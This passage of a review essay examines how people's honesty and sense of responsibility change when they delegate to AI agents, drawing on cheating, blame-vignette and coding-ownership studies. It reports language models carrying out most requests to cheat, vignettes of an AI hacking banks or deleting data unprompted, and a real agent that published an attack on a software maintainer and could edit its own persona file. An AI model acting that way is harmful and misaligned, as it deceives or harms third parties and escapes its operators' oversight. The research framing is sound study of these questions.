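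Deniability can't explain all of the cheating. A quarter of participants who wrote explicit rules cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported the rolls themselves, a difference the researchers had not expected. Writing a rule once may feel less like lying than entering a false number for each roll, or programming may make the task feel like a puzzle in which the goal is the highest score. This smaller drop in honesty may be more relevant to felt responsibility than the drop on the dial, because participants still decided exactly what would be reported and only left the reporting to the program.

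The dial also differs from written rules by offering dishonesty as a setting. A participant who sees "maximize profit" on the experimenters' dial may conclude that they don't mind which setting she picks. The training data have the same problem, because two of the three sets contained false reports. People may therefore have cheated more because the interface suggested that cheating was acceptable. If so, they could have felt just as responsible for their choice but not thought it was wrong.

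The researchers ran a follow-up with dial labels ranging from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", and report that the results held. This makes it less likely that the original wording misled people, for instance because "accuracy" sounded like a technical quality rather than honesty. But the new dial, like the old one, presents profit as a legitimate setting, so the follow-up can't show whether deniability or permission explains the results. Labels such as "report truthfully" and "lie on every roll" wouldn't show this either, because they would remove both at once.

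A better test would keep the vague dial but tell participants clearly that the experimenters want true reports. If people still cheated as much, permission could not be the main reason. Researchers could also measure what people think is acceptable. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) does this for games about dividing money, measuring how socially appropriate people find various splits when a language model decides for someone. A similar survey about the dial would show whether people regard "maximize profit" as dishonest at all.

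### Instructions in plain language

Operators mostly instruct today's agents by typing or speaking. In principle, this offers as much deniability as the dial, because an instruction like "earn me as much as you can" doesn't mention lying. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model, then state what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll.

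Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the figure for explicit rules and far below the figure of about 85% for the dial. Independent raters who read the instructions put the share at 40%. Some participants asked openly for cheating. One instruction the Max Planck Institute quotes includes the words "please cheat for the maximum".

The deniability explanation doesn't easily account for this result, since people could have hidden their intent with vague wording and mostly didn't. Perhaps deniability works best when somebody else supplies the vague wording, because a person who writes the hint herself knows why she is writing it. The permission explanation fits a little better, because a blank text box doesn't suggest cheating as an option. Yet seeing that cheating is possible evidently isn't enough to make most people request it,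 since the participants had also watched short videos in which reports were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest, and most still asked for honesty.

When the interface stayed the same, the researchers found no reliable evidence that people asked the language model to cheat more than they asked the human. If a real human received about as many requests to cheat as the model did, giving the model a human name and face probably wouldn't change the number much.

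A fourth study used tax reporting instead of die rolls. The 695 participants in the analysis earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, which most of them supported strongly, so lying took money from a cause they cared about. On average, participants wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machine agents to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, costing the Red Cross about 0.7 cents for every dollar earned. Köbis and colleagues point out that even two percentage points could add up to a lot across a whole tax system. Independent raters saw no difference between the instructions for humans and those for machines, so the extra dishonesty was hard to detect from the text.

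The agents' compliance differed much more than the requests did. In the die game, human agents carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans often refused even though they could earn a bonus by doing what the participant wanted. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little about current agents from these rates. But the human refusals suggest that an operator can lose a useful check by delegating to a machine that complies without comment, because an assistant who says no makes her employer think again about the request.

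People can also delegate without giving any instructions, by choosing an agent based on its record. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar result with human agents only: people deciding how much to give away tended to hire whoever would give the least. An operator who picks the agent with the best sales figures might be doing something similar without writing any dishonest instructions.

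### From cheating to felt responsibility

If the vague interfaces worked by making people feel less responsible, participants' answers to direct questions should reflect that. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty they felt about their bonus and how responsible they felt for their choices. They collected such measures in all four studies, but the results had no clear interpretation. Participants answered at the end, after they had had time to justify their choices to themselves, so they may have felt less responsible while choosing than they later reported. Still, the experiments provide almost no evidence that interfaces change behaviour by changing felt responsibility, although they provide strong evidence that interfaces do change behaviour.

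Cheating also differs from the inbox case, because a person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" wants the extra money and gets it, while the operator did not want to lose the lease. The die game shows how readily people let a machine do something dubious for their benefit, but it shows much less about whether they would admit responsibility for an accident.

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) measured both how people behaved and how responsible they felt, in an experiment with 399 people at the University of Jena. The decision makers could choose a fair split, in which everyone received €10, or a selfish one, in which they received €12 and another person received €2. Some decided alone. Others decided with a second person, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made the second person's decision, and participants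 knew that it chose the selfish split as often as people in earlier pairs had.

After choosing, but before learning the outcome, people rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those who shared the decision with a person. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those who shared it with a person, but this difference was not reliable. Together, these figures imply that people felt roughly 16 points less responsible with a computer than alone.

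Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected the computer to be a poor partner for sharing responsibility, because it has no free will and can't suffer from blame. The ratings suggest that people can share responsibility with it anyway. (The conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the abstracts of the later versions report none. The contrast may depend on which comparison they emphasise, since the 2018 results contain both a clear effect of sharing and no clear effect of the partner being a machine.)

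But behaviour hardly changed. Selfish choices were most common in human pairs, less common with the computer and least common among people deciding alone, but none of these differences was reliable, and neither were the differences in guilt. With about 60 decision makers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. An older experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel describe found a large effect, with 26% of people choosing the selfish option when deciding alone and 65% when a second person also had to agree.

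On the 2018 evidence, people can feel noticeably less responsible without behaving much worse. Participants' lower responsibility ratings were partly accurate, because one person's selfish choice no longer determined the outcome, although anyone could still have guaranteed the fair split. The computer had an equal vote in the decision rather than carrying out the participant's wishes as an agent would.

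### Handing a mean decision to ChatGPT

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) comes closer to delegation. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they accepted a longer experiment. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by telling the recipient a code needed for payment. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program and kept the procedure the same, to separate the effect of the AI seeming responsible from the effect of the extra step.

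Tontrup and Sprigman found that about 35% of participants involved the AI despite the delay, and that these people gave significantly less. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people use AI to offload some of their moral responsibility. If they are right, their experiment links felt responsibility to behaviour more directly than the die game does.

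However, participants chose whether to involve the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that involving it made them give less. People who already meant to give little may have been more likely to involve it. This explanation is less likely because participants with a generous disposition involved the AI more often than selfish ones did. We would expect that if involving the AI eased guilt about giving little, since selfish people wouldn't need that relief. But generous people may also use the AI to get a second opinion on what is fair.

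The link with attributed responsibility is also open to doubt, because people may decide to use the AI first and then persuade themselves that it shares the responsibility. To test this, researchers could tell some participants that the AI is responsible for the transfer and others that it is not, and see whether this changes who uses it and how much they give.

People don't always prefer to pass moral decisions to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants had to delegate a decision that affected somebody else, either to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved. Only about 27% chose the algorithm. Impartial observers also gave larger rewards to participants who delegated to a person, whatever the outcome. Operators who worry about how others will judge them may therefore have a reason not to use an agent, at least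 when others can see that they used one. Tontrup and Sprigman, however, describe AI as a way of shedding responsibility that is hard to monitor.

### When programming makes people fairer

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* that acting through a machine can improve behaviour. In their first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played a game in groups of four. When their simulated car stopped, each player had to choose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which made that player more comfortable but was worse for everybody. Half decided at that moment, and the other half programmed the car in advance. Over ten rounds, those who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

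The result held in larger experiments, and the series had 1,225 participants in total. It also held when people could change their program at any time, when the other players behaved selfishly, and in an abstract version of the game without cars. Gratch says in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human intermediaries.

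De Melo and colleagues attribute the effect to attention. Someone sitting in a hot car thinks about the heat, while someone programming the car beforehand thinks less about immediate relief and more about what would be good for everyone. This explanation doesn't involve responsibility. People may have felt just as responsible as usual for what the machine did, both when they behaved better in this experiment and when they cheated in the die game.

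Delegation can reduce honesty even when people write explicit rules rather than set vague goals. In the die game, honesty fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote explicit rules. This may be partly because almost everyone was honest when reporting their own rolls, which left little room for honesty to rise and a lot of room for it to fall. The temptations also differed between the games. Nobody in the car game had to lie, and each player gained when the others cooperated, whereas a liar in the die game took money only from the experimenters. Thinking ahead may help only when the main temptation is an immediate reward.

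### Remedies for the agent and remedies for the operator

Köbis and colleagues tested remedies only on the models. They gave four models the requests for full cheating and added a warning, either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the participant's message. In the die game, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to reduce cheating by three of the four models. A flat prohibition on misreporting, placed at the end of the participant's message, worked best. The researchers note that this is hard to use widely because someone has to write a specific prohibition for every task.

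That prohibition might also affect the operator. If she saw "You are not permitted to misreport" beneath her own request, she might reconsider it, and she could no longer believe that a high setting was just another option. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because the researchers added the warnings after the participants had written their instructions.

Köbis and colleagues recommend always letting operators do the task themselves, or making that the default. After trying both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. The second study allows a rough estimate of how much the option could help. About half of the people with access to the dial used it, and only about 15% of those were honest. If the other half were as honest as the people who had no program to use, about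 55% would be honest overall. That would be a large improvement on 15%, but it would come entirely from people who didn't delegate. The option is also of little use to an operator who bought an agent because she doesn't want to do the work.

The researchers also advise designers to avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction. A dial could show the consequences of each setting before the operator confirms it, such as "With this setting, the agent will report some of your 1s as 6s". This would make the instruction as explicit as a written rule without the operator having to write one. In the die game, honesty was about 60 percentage points higher with explicit rules than with the dial, so the gain could be large, though some of that gap may come from permission rather than deniability.

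*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for more research on mechanisms that reduce the problems of delegating to AI, whether developers build them into agents or use them to control agents while they run. These mechanisms also act mainly on the agent. To learn whether a design affects the operator, researchers would have to vary what she sees before she gives the instruction and ask her then how responsible she feels, before she learns how much money the agent has made her.

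## Vignette studies of how people divide blame with AI

In the delegation experiments, most machines did what their users wanted. Accidents are harder to stage, so researchers often describe them instead. In a vignette study, participants read a short story in which an AI system contributes to harm, then say how responsible or blameworthy each party is. Researchers vary the story slightly between participants, for example by replacing the AI with a human, and compare the answers.

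Vignettes come closest to felt responsibility when the story addresses participants as "you", because they then judge an imagined version of themselves. If the story is about someone called Jo, they judge another person.

The type of scale matters too. When participants divide a fixed total of blame, any extra blame for the AI leaves less for everyone else. Only separate scales, which let participants give both the human and the AI 90 out of 100, can show whether people who blame the AI more really blame the human less.

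### Lending teams with an AI member

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies about an imaginary bank, with 1,801 participants in total. In Study 1, 302 people imagined working in the loans department alongside either an AI system or a human colleague. The two team members checked each applicant's documents and decided how much the bank should lend. Later, the bank received complaints of discrimination, and an internal audit held the team responsible. Nothing in the story showed which member had made the mistake.

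Participants then moved a slider between "You" and the other team member. On a scale where 100 means that all the responsibility is one's own, the average was 47.81 with the AI and 40.81 with the colleague. In the other studies, participants used three sliders, which covered whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. These are the average shares that participants gave to the person they were judging:

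| Study | Team's mistake | Person judged | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Falsified finances | Another employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Unaffordable loans | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Another employee | 64 | 55 |

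In every comparison, the person got a larger share of the blame when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies by publishing an analysis plan beforehand, and Study 1's result would be weak evidence on its own (p = 0.036). But the later differences were larger and much less likely to arise by chance, so the pattern seems solid.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the effect is strong enough to override people's tendency to protect themselves. Participants in Study 4 still showed that tendency, taking 8 to 10 points less for themselves than they gave "Jo" in the same position. But having an AI teammate instead of a human one raised their own share by about as much, so people who imagined working with an AI took roughly the share that others gave Jo for working with a colleague.

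It is less clear that anyone felt more responsible. In Study 1, participants still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. The higher self-ratings in Studies 3 and 4 may partly reflect the question about punishment, since it is hard to see how a bank could punish its software. The shared scale can also move towards the human just because the participant holds the teammate less responsible. Suppose a participant would rate her own responsibility at 60 out of 100 in either team, a human colleague's at 60 and an AI's at 50. Her share would rise from 50% with the colleague to about 55% with the AI, although she felt no more responsible.

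Nobody in these studies imagined doing the job alone, either. Both the military cadets and the people in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment felt less responsible when a computer was involved than when they decided alone. This is compatible with the bank studies, since a loan officer could feel more responsible working with an AI than with a colleague, but less responsible than if she worked alone. An operator who gives an agent a task she used to do herself moves from working alone to working with an AI, and the bank studies can't show how that change affects her sense of responsibility.

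### Autonomy or mind

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their result by *perceived autonomy*, or how freely each team member seems to plan and decide. They think people see an AI as working within limits others set, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it.

In Study 2, participants also used sliders to rate which team member had more freedom, independence and say in the work. On a scale where 50 means equal, they put the human at about 71 when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was another employee. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by about 12 points. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of those points, leaving about 7 unexplained. The 5-point estimate is itself uncertain because participants divided the responsibility before they answered the questions about autonomy. Some may have decided that the human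 was more responsible and then described that person as freer to fit that judgment.

One rival explanation is that AI threatens people's sense of worth, so they own up to mistakes to show they still matter. Study 3 makes this unlikely, because participants felt about as devalued by an AI teammate as by a human one.

Mind perception did not explain the result either. In Study 4, participants rated how well the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI averaged 3.6 out of 7 and the human teammate between 4.6 and 5.0, but these ratings were not reliably related to how participants divided responsibility. If that is right, an agent's permissions should affect blame more than its personality does. Limiting what Sophie, the humanlike email agent, can do without asking might then lead people to hold her operator more responsible, while making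 her less chatty would not. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if people saw the AI as having broad authority to act. They did not test this, although operators give agents that kind of authority.

### Giving the AI a mind or a new label

Nyilasy and colleagues measured how much mind people saw in the AI, but Joo (2024) tried to change it in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. In one study, 163 people read about an AI that either gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or hid important news from the public. Some read a version that described the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. Participants rated blame for each party on a separate 7-point scale, and this description raised blame for the AI from 2.36 to 3.03. Blame for the programmers and the company also rose slightly, though not reliably, whereas it should have fallen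 if participants had been transferring blame from humans to the AI.

In another of Joo's studies, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility for an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as Tony, who made intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Because the total was fixed, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Both differences are also shaky, since they are significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores any difference in the direction opposite to the prediction. Joo urges caution because the apparent scapegoating disappeared when each party's responsibility was rated on a separate scale. She also never asked about the AI's users.

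A new label can also raise blame for a machine. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) had 145 people read about accidents in many settings, such as a car factory where moving equipment drove a metal rod into a worker's shoulder. Participants blamed the equipment 0.29 points more on a 7-point scale when it was labeled an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". Blame for the manager in charge of safety changed by only 0.03 points, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of even a tenth of a point.

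In a later study, 282 people read about an armed robot that fatally wounded a girl during a military raid. They blamed the robot more when it had more sophisticated abilities (3.53 against 2.95). They blamed the commanding officer equally in both versions, and the technical operator who deployed the robot almost equally (4.73 and 4.90, a difference well within what chance could produce). Following an order is not quite the same as setting an agent a goal, but the robot's greater sophistication did little to excuse the operator.

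Human responsibility did fall in a study of AI art, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The study was inspired by *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500. Christie's had said that an algorithm created it, although a French art collective chose, printed and sold the image, apparently using code that another artist had put online. Participants read about a similar work that either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law. One version of the story described the AI as an artist's tool, and another described it as an artist.

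When the AI was described as the artist, participants assigned more responsibility to it and less to the human artist. They also gave the human artist less of the prize money or fine. But some of the responsibility went to another human, the technologist who created the learning algorithm. Describing an agent as independent may therefore make its operator look less responsible and its developer more so.

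Epstein and colleagues point out that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in how humanlike the language was. The human artist makes fewer artistic decisions when the AI makes some of them, and participants may have taken this into account. By contrast, calling a machine a robot did not change the safety manager's job. In another study by Epstein and colleagues, everyone read the same description of the AI. People who saw it as more humanlike gave it more responsibility, but they did not give the human artist any less.

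Blaming the AI more therefore doesn't generally mean blaming the human less. People seem to excuse a human when they think she decided less, not because they also blame the AI. In Hinds and colleagues' parts depot study, too, students who blamed the robot more felt only slightly less responsible themselves.

### Who gave the order and who carried it out

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who decided what in stories where an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100.

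When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. This shift may not be purely a transfer of blame, because ordering a crime is also worse than asking for money. In a third version, the AI decided by itself to seek power and needed money for that. The ratings were almost the same, at 49 for the user and 73 for the AI, so participants still gave the user a good deal of blame for a plan that was entirely the AI's.

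Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The average blame ratings were:

| Instruction | Role | When a human had the role | When an AI had the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking banks | Giving the instruction | 87 | 57 |
| Make money by hacking banks | Carrying it out | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | Giving the instruction | 50 | 26 |
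| Make money | Carrying it out | 94 | 74 |

In all four cases, participants blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. Carro and Lagnado think this is because an AI with detailed orders seems to have little choice, whereas a human could refuse. That fits the autonomy explanation of the bank studies.

These ratings give operators an incentive to state only a goal, because they then keep about half the blame, while spelling out a harmful method leaves them with nearly all of it. In the die game, people cheated more when they could set a vague goal, and here onlookers judged a vague goal more leniently. The comparison is imperfect because the user in the hacking story did not intend anything dishonest, whereas a person who turns a dial to "maximize profit" often does. Onlookers might be less lenient if they knew the operator expected the harm.

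The user also got less blame when the story included more parties. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants blamed the AI about as much as before but the user less, even though this user had left the AI unsupervised. In another version, they described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although she had given the same instruction.

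The scales were separate, so participants could have blamed the user as much as before. This is Bandura's diffusion of responsibility, measured in observers' judgments. It suggests that describing an agent's components in detail could make its operator look less responsible, even if the description helps her understand the system. However, participants read the one-part and two-part versions in separate studies, and their average ages were about 38 and 45, so some of the difference may come from the groups rather than the stories. The same caution applies to the comparison with swapped roles.

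### Reassigning the AI's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on what happens to an AI's share of the blame when jurors learn that a court can't make it pay damages. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, and each read two of four cases, such as one in which an AI deletes a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

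About 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One wrote that the AI had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and someone might say much the same about the lease. Jurors who blamed the AI more were at most slightly more likely to see a mind in the AI systems they used every day.

Three jurors happened to start with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

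| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror gives the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another raises every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another blames the victim and user more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nyilasy's bank workers might have faced a similar choice if they could not have used the slider to blame the software. Of the 97 decisions in which jurors had blamed the AI, 73% ended with a larger share of blame for the victim, the user or both. The user's share grew in about half of them. Much of the increase was proportional, as in the second juror's answer in the table. The victim or user gained more blame than a proportional increase would have given them in 27% of decisions, and the user did in about one in six.

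Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and compare it to Elish's moral crumple zone. The term "leakage" implies that the company should take on all of the AI's fault, a view the researchers give legal arguments for but don't fully commit to. They had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may come from people reconsidering their first answers. Even so, a user who blames her agent can't count on that blame staying with the agent or moving to the company.

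### Imagined and real failures

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how people judge others. Only Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to judge themselves, and the loan in question was imaginary. Participants risked nothing by accepting 56% of the blame, whereas a real loan officer might lose her job. She would also have reasons to defend herself that no participant had, such as remembering that she had questioned the AI's figures and been told they were fine.

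Joo describes research by Dong and Bocian in which people who made decisions with an AI tended to take responsibility for good outcomes and assign it to the AI for bad ones. This could be consistent with the bank studies, which it seems to contradict, because people may shift blame onto an AI but shift less than they would onto a colleague. In Study 1 at the bank, participants put about 52% of the responsibility on an AI teammate and 59% on a human one.

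A real failure doesn't always make people more defensive. In the money game that Kawai and colleagues ran, people held themselves more responsible than their partners, but only a little money was at stake. No study has compared people who lived through a failure with people who only imagined the same one, so it is hard to say whether a real operator would accept more or less responsibility than the bank studies suggest.

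Vignettes are a better guide to how other people will judge the operator than to how responsible she will feel. A manager reading an audit report, or a landlord who hears that an agent deleted the lease, knows about as much as a study participant does. The operator knows more, and may remember that she thought of telling the agent to leave her contracts alone but didn't bother.

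## What users of coding and personal agents report and do

Somebody must maintain the code that a coding agent writes and answer for it when it breaks. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a developer who skims an agent's change and approves it without noticing that it divides by zero. The program later crashes and a student can't enrol. The model wrote the faulty line and the developer approved it, but neither fact settles who owes the student a working service. Camargo also points out that a developer may make separate judgements about whether the code feels like theirs, whether to claim authorship of it and whether to accept responsibility for it.

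### Three levels of help

In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), 30 developers worked with a coding assistant at three levels of autonomy. The assistant offered minimal help at the lowest level, made substantial suggestions at the middle level, and wrote complete code at the highest.

The developers' sense that the code was theirs fell with each increase in AI assistance. They identified with the code about as much at the middle level as at the lowest, but much less when the AI wrote everything. At both higher levels they felt less responsible than at the lowest, but still somewhat responsible. Letting developers write part of the code may therefore preserve their identification with it but only some of their sense of responsibility.

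Their willingness to accept accountability for production systems (software that real users depend on) stayed about the same at every level, as did their willingness to describe how they had made the code. However, they became less comfortable telling technical reviewers that the code was theirs. Accountability may have stayed steady because developers see answering for the software they release as part of their job, no matter who wrote the code.

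This is encouraging, but nothing had gone wrong when the developers answered, so accepting accountability had as few consequences for them as for the participants in the imaginary bank. With 30 people, the experiment could also have missed a small drop. And because each developer tried all three levels, the contrast between the levels may have exaggerated the changes in ownership, a problem Wen and colleagues warn about for ratings in general.

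*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) studied writing from 2025 by four early adopters, then surveyed practitioners in 2026. Agents had taken on much more of the work by 2026, but humans were still accountable. Product team members in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) also saw responsibility as a human duty. They credited ownership to whoever had the idea and guided the process, even when AI wrote the software.

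People can hold both themselves and an AI tool responsible. In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024), 89.2% of respondents at a large company said they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% said the assistant had one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 85% held both views. These answers were about a duty to prevent a problem, though, and respondents might divide the blame differently after a copyright holder complained.

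### Students and the code they hand in

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Tag and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which computer science students had half an hour to solve three short programming problems. The analysis covers 29 students who had ChatGPT and 26 who had Google with its AI features turned off. On average, the ChatGPT group said that 44.6% of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 80.8% for the Google group. The ChatGPT group also scored lower on a questionnaire about psychological ownership (2.92 against 4.30 out of 5).

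The experimenters decided who got ChatGPT, so these differences are good evidence that access to it reduced ownership. But the percentage question partly measures who wrote the code, so a low answer may simply be accurate. Fifteen of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The average of 44.6% doesn't show that the typical student felt nearly half the code was hers, because the average would be about the same if the first group had claimed 7% of their code and the second 85%. The two groups' actual answers are unknown, but individual answers varied widely.

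The students who used ChatGPT got better marks for their code (89% against 69%) but remembered less of it. Immediately afterwards, 14 of the 29 could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 22 of the 26 who used Google. The experimenters did not ask who should be held responsible for a bug, so the results concern ownership and memory more than how responsible the students felt.

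In *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), eighteen pairs of students had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents, and 33 of the students answered a survey. The course asked for a written specification of each part before the agent coded it, a method meant to keep people in control, but agents submitted at least 69% of the specifications. The typical student claimed half of the ideas and a fifth of the code as their own, and only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs.

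Even so, 17 of the 33 felt responsible for the code's defects, including six who said they couldn't modify the code without the agent.

One student wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer". The student also reported that the project slipped out of control when it needed more code. The team's repository contained about 57,000 lines of generated filler that the application never used. This filler was added a day after the agent had warned that such files would artificially inflate the count. The student's comparison acknowledges that the AI wrote the code, but gives little indication of whether the student was checking it.

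### Does reading the code make it feel like yours?

Students who had read more of the agent's code before submitting it reported more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the students chose how much to read, so the result doesn't show that an interface that made people read their agents' code would increase their sense of ownership.

People who already felt the project was theirs may have read more of the code because they cared about it. Skill could also have led to both the reading and the sense of ownership. Confidence in programming correlated more strongly with ownership (0.57), and confident programmers find code easier to read and may feel more in charge for other reasons, such as knowing what to ask the agent for.

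Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Pinto and colleagues don't report how closely confidence and reading were related. If that correlation were 0.5, the link between reading and ownership among equally confident students would be

(0.43 − 0.57 × 0.5) ÷ √[(1 − 0.57²)(1 − 0.5²)] ≈ 0.20,

less than half the original figure. If it were 0.75, the link would practically disappear.

Project size may also matter. The applications ranged from 753 lines to more than 200,000, and a student could read all of the smallest in an evening. Students reported their own reading in a survey from their instructor, so those who wanted to seem conscientious might have overstated both reading and ownership. Pinto and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They calculated 36 correlations, including this one, without correcting for the number of tests, and about two would look significant by chance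 alone.

To find out whether reading helps, an instructor could give students similar projects and randomly choose who must read the agent's code before submitting it. Testing their understanding of the code would also be useful, since some might scroll through it without reading.

Project size can't explain differences within a pair, because both students worked on the same application. In 10 of 14 pairs, the student who made more submissions to the repository felt more ownership of the code, but did not reliably know it better. Directing an agent may make people feel that the result is theirs without helping them understand it, although the partner who was keener to begin with may also have taken charge.

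Checking and correcting code might do more to make people feel it is theirs than directing the agent or reading its output. *Exploring Emerging Norms of AI Disclosure in Programming Education* (2026) notes that ownership in programming often depends on integrating, debugging and testing code as well as writing it, and asks whether verifying an AI's code is enough to make it one's own. Pinto and colleagues cite evidence that ownership depends on how much students refine the output. This would favour interfaces that let people make real changes over ones that show them more information.

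### The ghostwriter effect

According to Camargo's summary of Draxler and colleagues (2024), users can feel little ownership of AI-generated text and still publicly declare themselves its authors. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

Traces of this appear in programming. Four of Pinto's 33 students would put a project in their portfolio even though they did not feel it was theirs. In the ChatGPT experiment, however, only two of the 29 students with ChatGPT claimed sole authorship. Eleven would have named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author, and the other 16 would have acknowledged it or listed it as a secondary author. But the question they answered offered ChatGPT as a possible author, a reminder that job applicants don't get when they fill in a portfolio.

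Claiming authorship doesn't necessarily show that someone accepts responsibility, because authors receive credit as well as complaints. Someone might put her name on an AI-written report because she is willing to defend it or because she wants a promotion, and readers couldn't tell which until one of them found an error. Seo's developers showed nearly the opposite pattern to someone who claims authorship for the credit. As the AI did more, they became less comfortable claiming the code but remained willing to answer for it.

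Camargo asks whether people would attribute code the same way after a success as after a failure, and notes that the programming studies he cites can't answer this. Researchers could have people finish a project with an agent, tell half of them that the project had failed in use, and then ask who wrote the code.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

One operator has publicly described what happened after an agent harmed somebody. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts.

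The agent had offered the project a small change that might make the software faster (Willison, 2026). PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to its post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping". The agent later published an apology.

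The operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes their statement at length in a post available in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts. The operator gave it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own reminders and blog about its work. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared.

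They also published SOUL.md, the agent's persona file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it used none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

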